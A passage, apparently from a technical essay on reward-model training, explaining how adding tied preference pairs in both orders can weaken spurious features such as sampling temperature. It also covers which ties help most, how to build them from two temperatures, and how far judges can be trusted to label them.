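Averaged over five runs, accuracy in the reversed test rose from 64.1% without ties to 86.4% when half the data were ties. The first 10% of ties gave 11.4 of those 22.3 points. Accuracy also varied less between runs. In a separate test on a small neural network, ties helped little when there were few training pairs, but helped more as the dataset grew. We would expect this if ties reduce the part of the error that more ordinary data can't remove.

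### Which ties help most?

Moya and colleagues note that a limited number of ties helps more if the pairs differ in the features that carry the most weight. One way to find such pairs may be to look for ties to which the model assigns a large margin m. The gradient of the loss for a single tie with respect to m is proportional to σ(m) − σ(−m), which is 0.96 at m = 4, 0.46 at m = 1 and zero at m = 0, where the model already treats the responses as equal and learns nothing from the tie.

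A developer could therefore train once without ties, use that model to score a pool of candidate ties, and keep those with the largest margins. These are also the candidates most likely not to be real ties, since the model may prefer one response because it really is better, so they are worth checking again before training.

The counterfactual energy of candidates left out of training can show how much of the bias remains afterwards.

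### Making ties from two temperatures

A developer can also train on the temperature ties described earlier for testing, such as two equally good maths answers sampled at T = 0.3 and T = 0.9. Each pair appears twice in the training data, once with the colder answer as chosen and once with the hotter one. Any feature that reveals the temperature then appears equally often in the chosen and rejected answers of these pairs.

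The same sampling run can supply the ordinary pairs. If the model solves each of 10,000 problems 60% of the time at either temperature, with independent attempts, both answers will be right for about 3,600 problems, which are candidates for ties. Exactly one answer will be right for about 4,800. An answer key can label these pairs, and each temperature will win about half of them without any balancing. Both answers will be wrong for the remaining 1,600, which are harder to use because one wrong solution may contain much better reasoning than the other.

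Real problems vary in difficulty, so more of them would have two right or two wrong answers, and fewer would give mixed pairs. Any filter on length and clarity also removes some of the tied pairs. Still, a developer with an answer key can get both mixed and tied pairs from one dataset.

Adding ties is not enough if the untied pairs carry little information beyond temperature. If a developer keeps the temperature labels and adds ties until they make up 30% of the data, the colder response wins the other 70%. Counting each tie as half a win, it wins 85% of the time overall. If nothing else distinguishes tied pairs from untied ones, this caps an ideal learner's preference for the colder response at log-odds of about 1.7, but the learner still learns temperature. When correctness barely differs between temperatures 0.3 and 0.9, the labels contain almost nothing else to learn, and adding ties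 doesn't change that.

NVIDIA's recipe requires its judge to pick a winner for every pair, so ties are lost. Allowing a verdict of "equal" and training on the tied pairs in both orders would weaken the confound using the same responses.

### Who decides that two answers are equally good?

Many people use temperature labels because they have no reliable judge. Training on ties seems to require such a judge, and perhaps a more accurate one, since a judge that can't detect a difference may label a pair a tie when a better judge would pick a clear winner.

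Moya and colleagues answer that ties needn't be exact. The tied pairs in their hotel data differed slightly in quality, and in a simulation, approximate ties still sharply reduced the spurious weights. Because the labels are random, a missed difference in quality only weakens what the model learns about quality, without pushing it toward worse answers.

The two-feature example shows how much harm that might do. With 30% ties and a fivefold squared difference in likelihood, the weights were 0.13 on correctness and 0.24 on likelihood. If the judge is so poor that its "ties" differ in correctness as much as ordinary pairs do, the weights become 0.09 and 0.25. The model learns less about correctness, but it still does better than without ties, when the weight on correctness was slightly negative.

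This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are unrelated to temperature. If a judge overlooks errors in fluent text, many of its ties will pair a fluent wrong answer with a clumsier right one. Training on these ties in both orders would teach the model to treat the two answers as equal, which would remove part of the signal for correctness along with the preference for fluency. A judge that can't rank answers may still be good enough to find ties, but only if it isn't biased towards the feature that the ties are meant to neutralise.

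Some ties need no such judgement, because a program can change a known spurious feature directly, as in the hotel test. If a feature such as length or formatting is only suspected of being spurious, a model can rewrite a response to change that feature while keeping its content. Neither method works well for temperature, and a rewrite would replace the original words with the rewriting model's own.

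For features that nobody can name, Moya and colleagues suggest building ties across prompts. For example, a question about tides could be paired with two answers about chess, one sampled at T = 0.3 and the other at T = 0.9. Neither answers the question, so they are equally useless and no judge is needed. However, the model can easily tell these pairs from real ones, so it might learn to ignore temperature only in irrelevant answers. Moya and colleagues leave open how to construct ties automatically.

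For maths and code, answer keys and tests already largely determine whether two responses are equally good. Ties are hardest to establish in open-ended writing, because two good stories rarely have the same merits and temperature affects qualities that readers disagree about.
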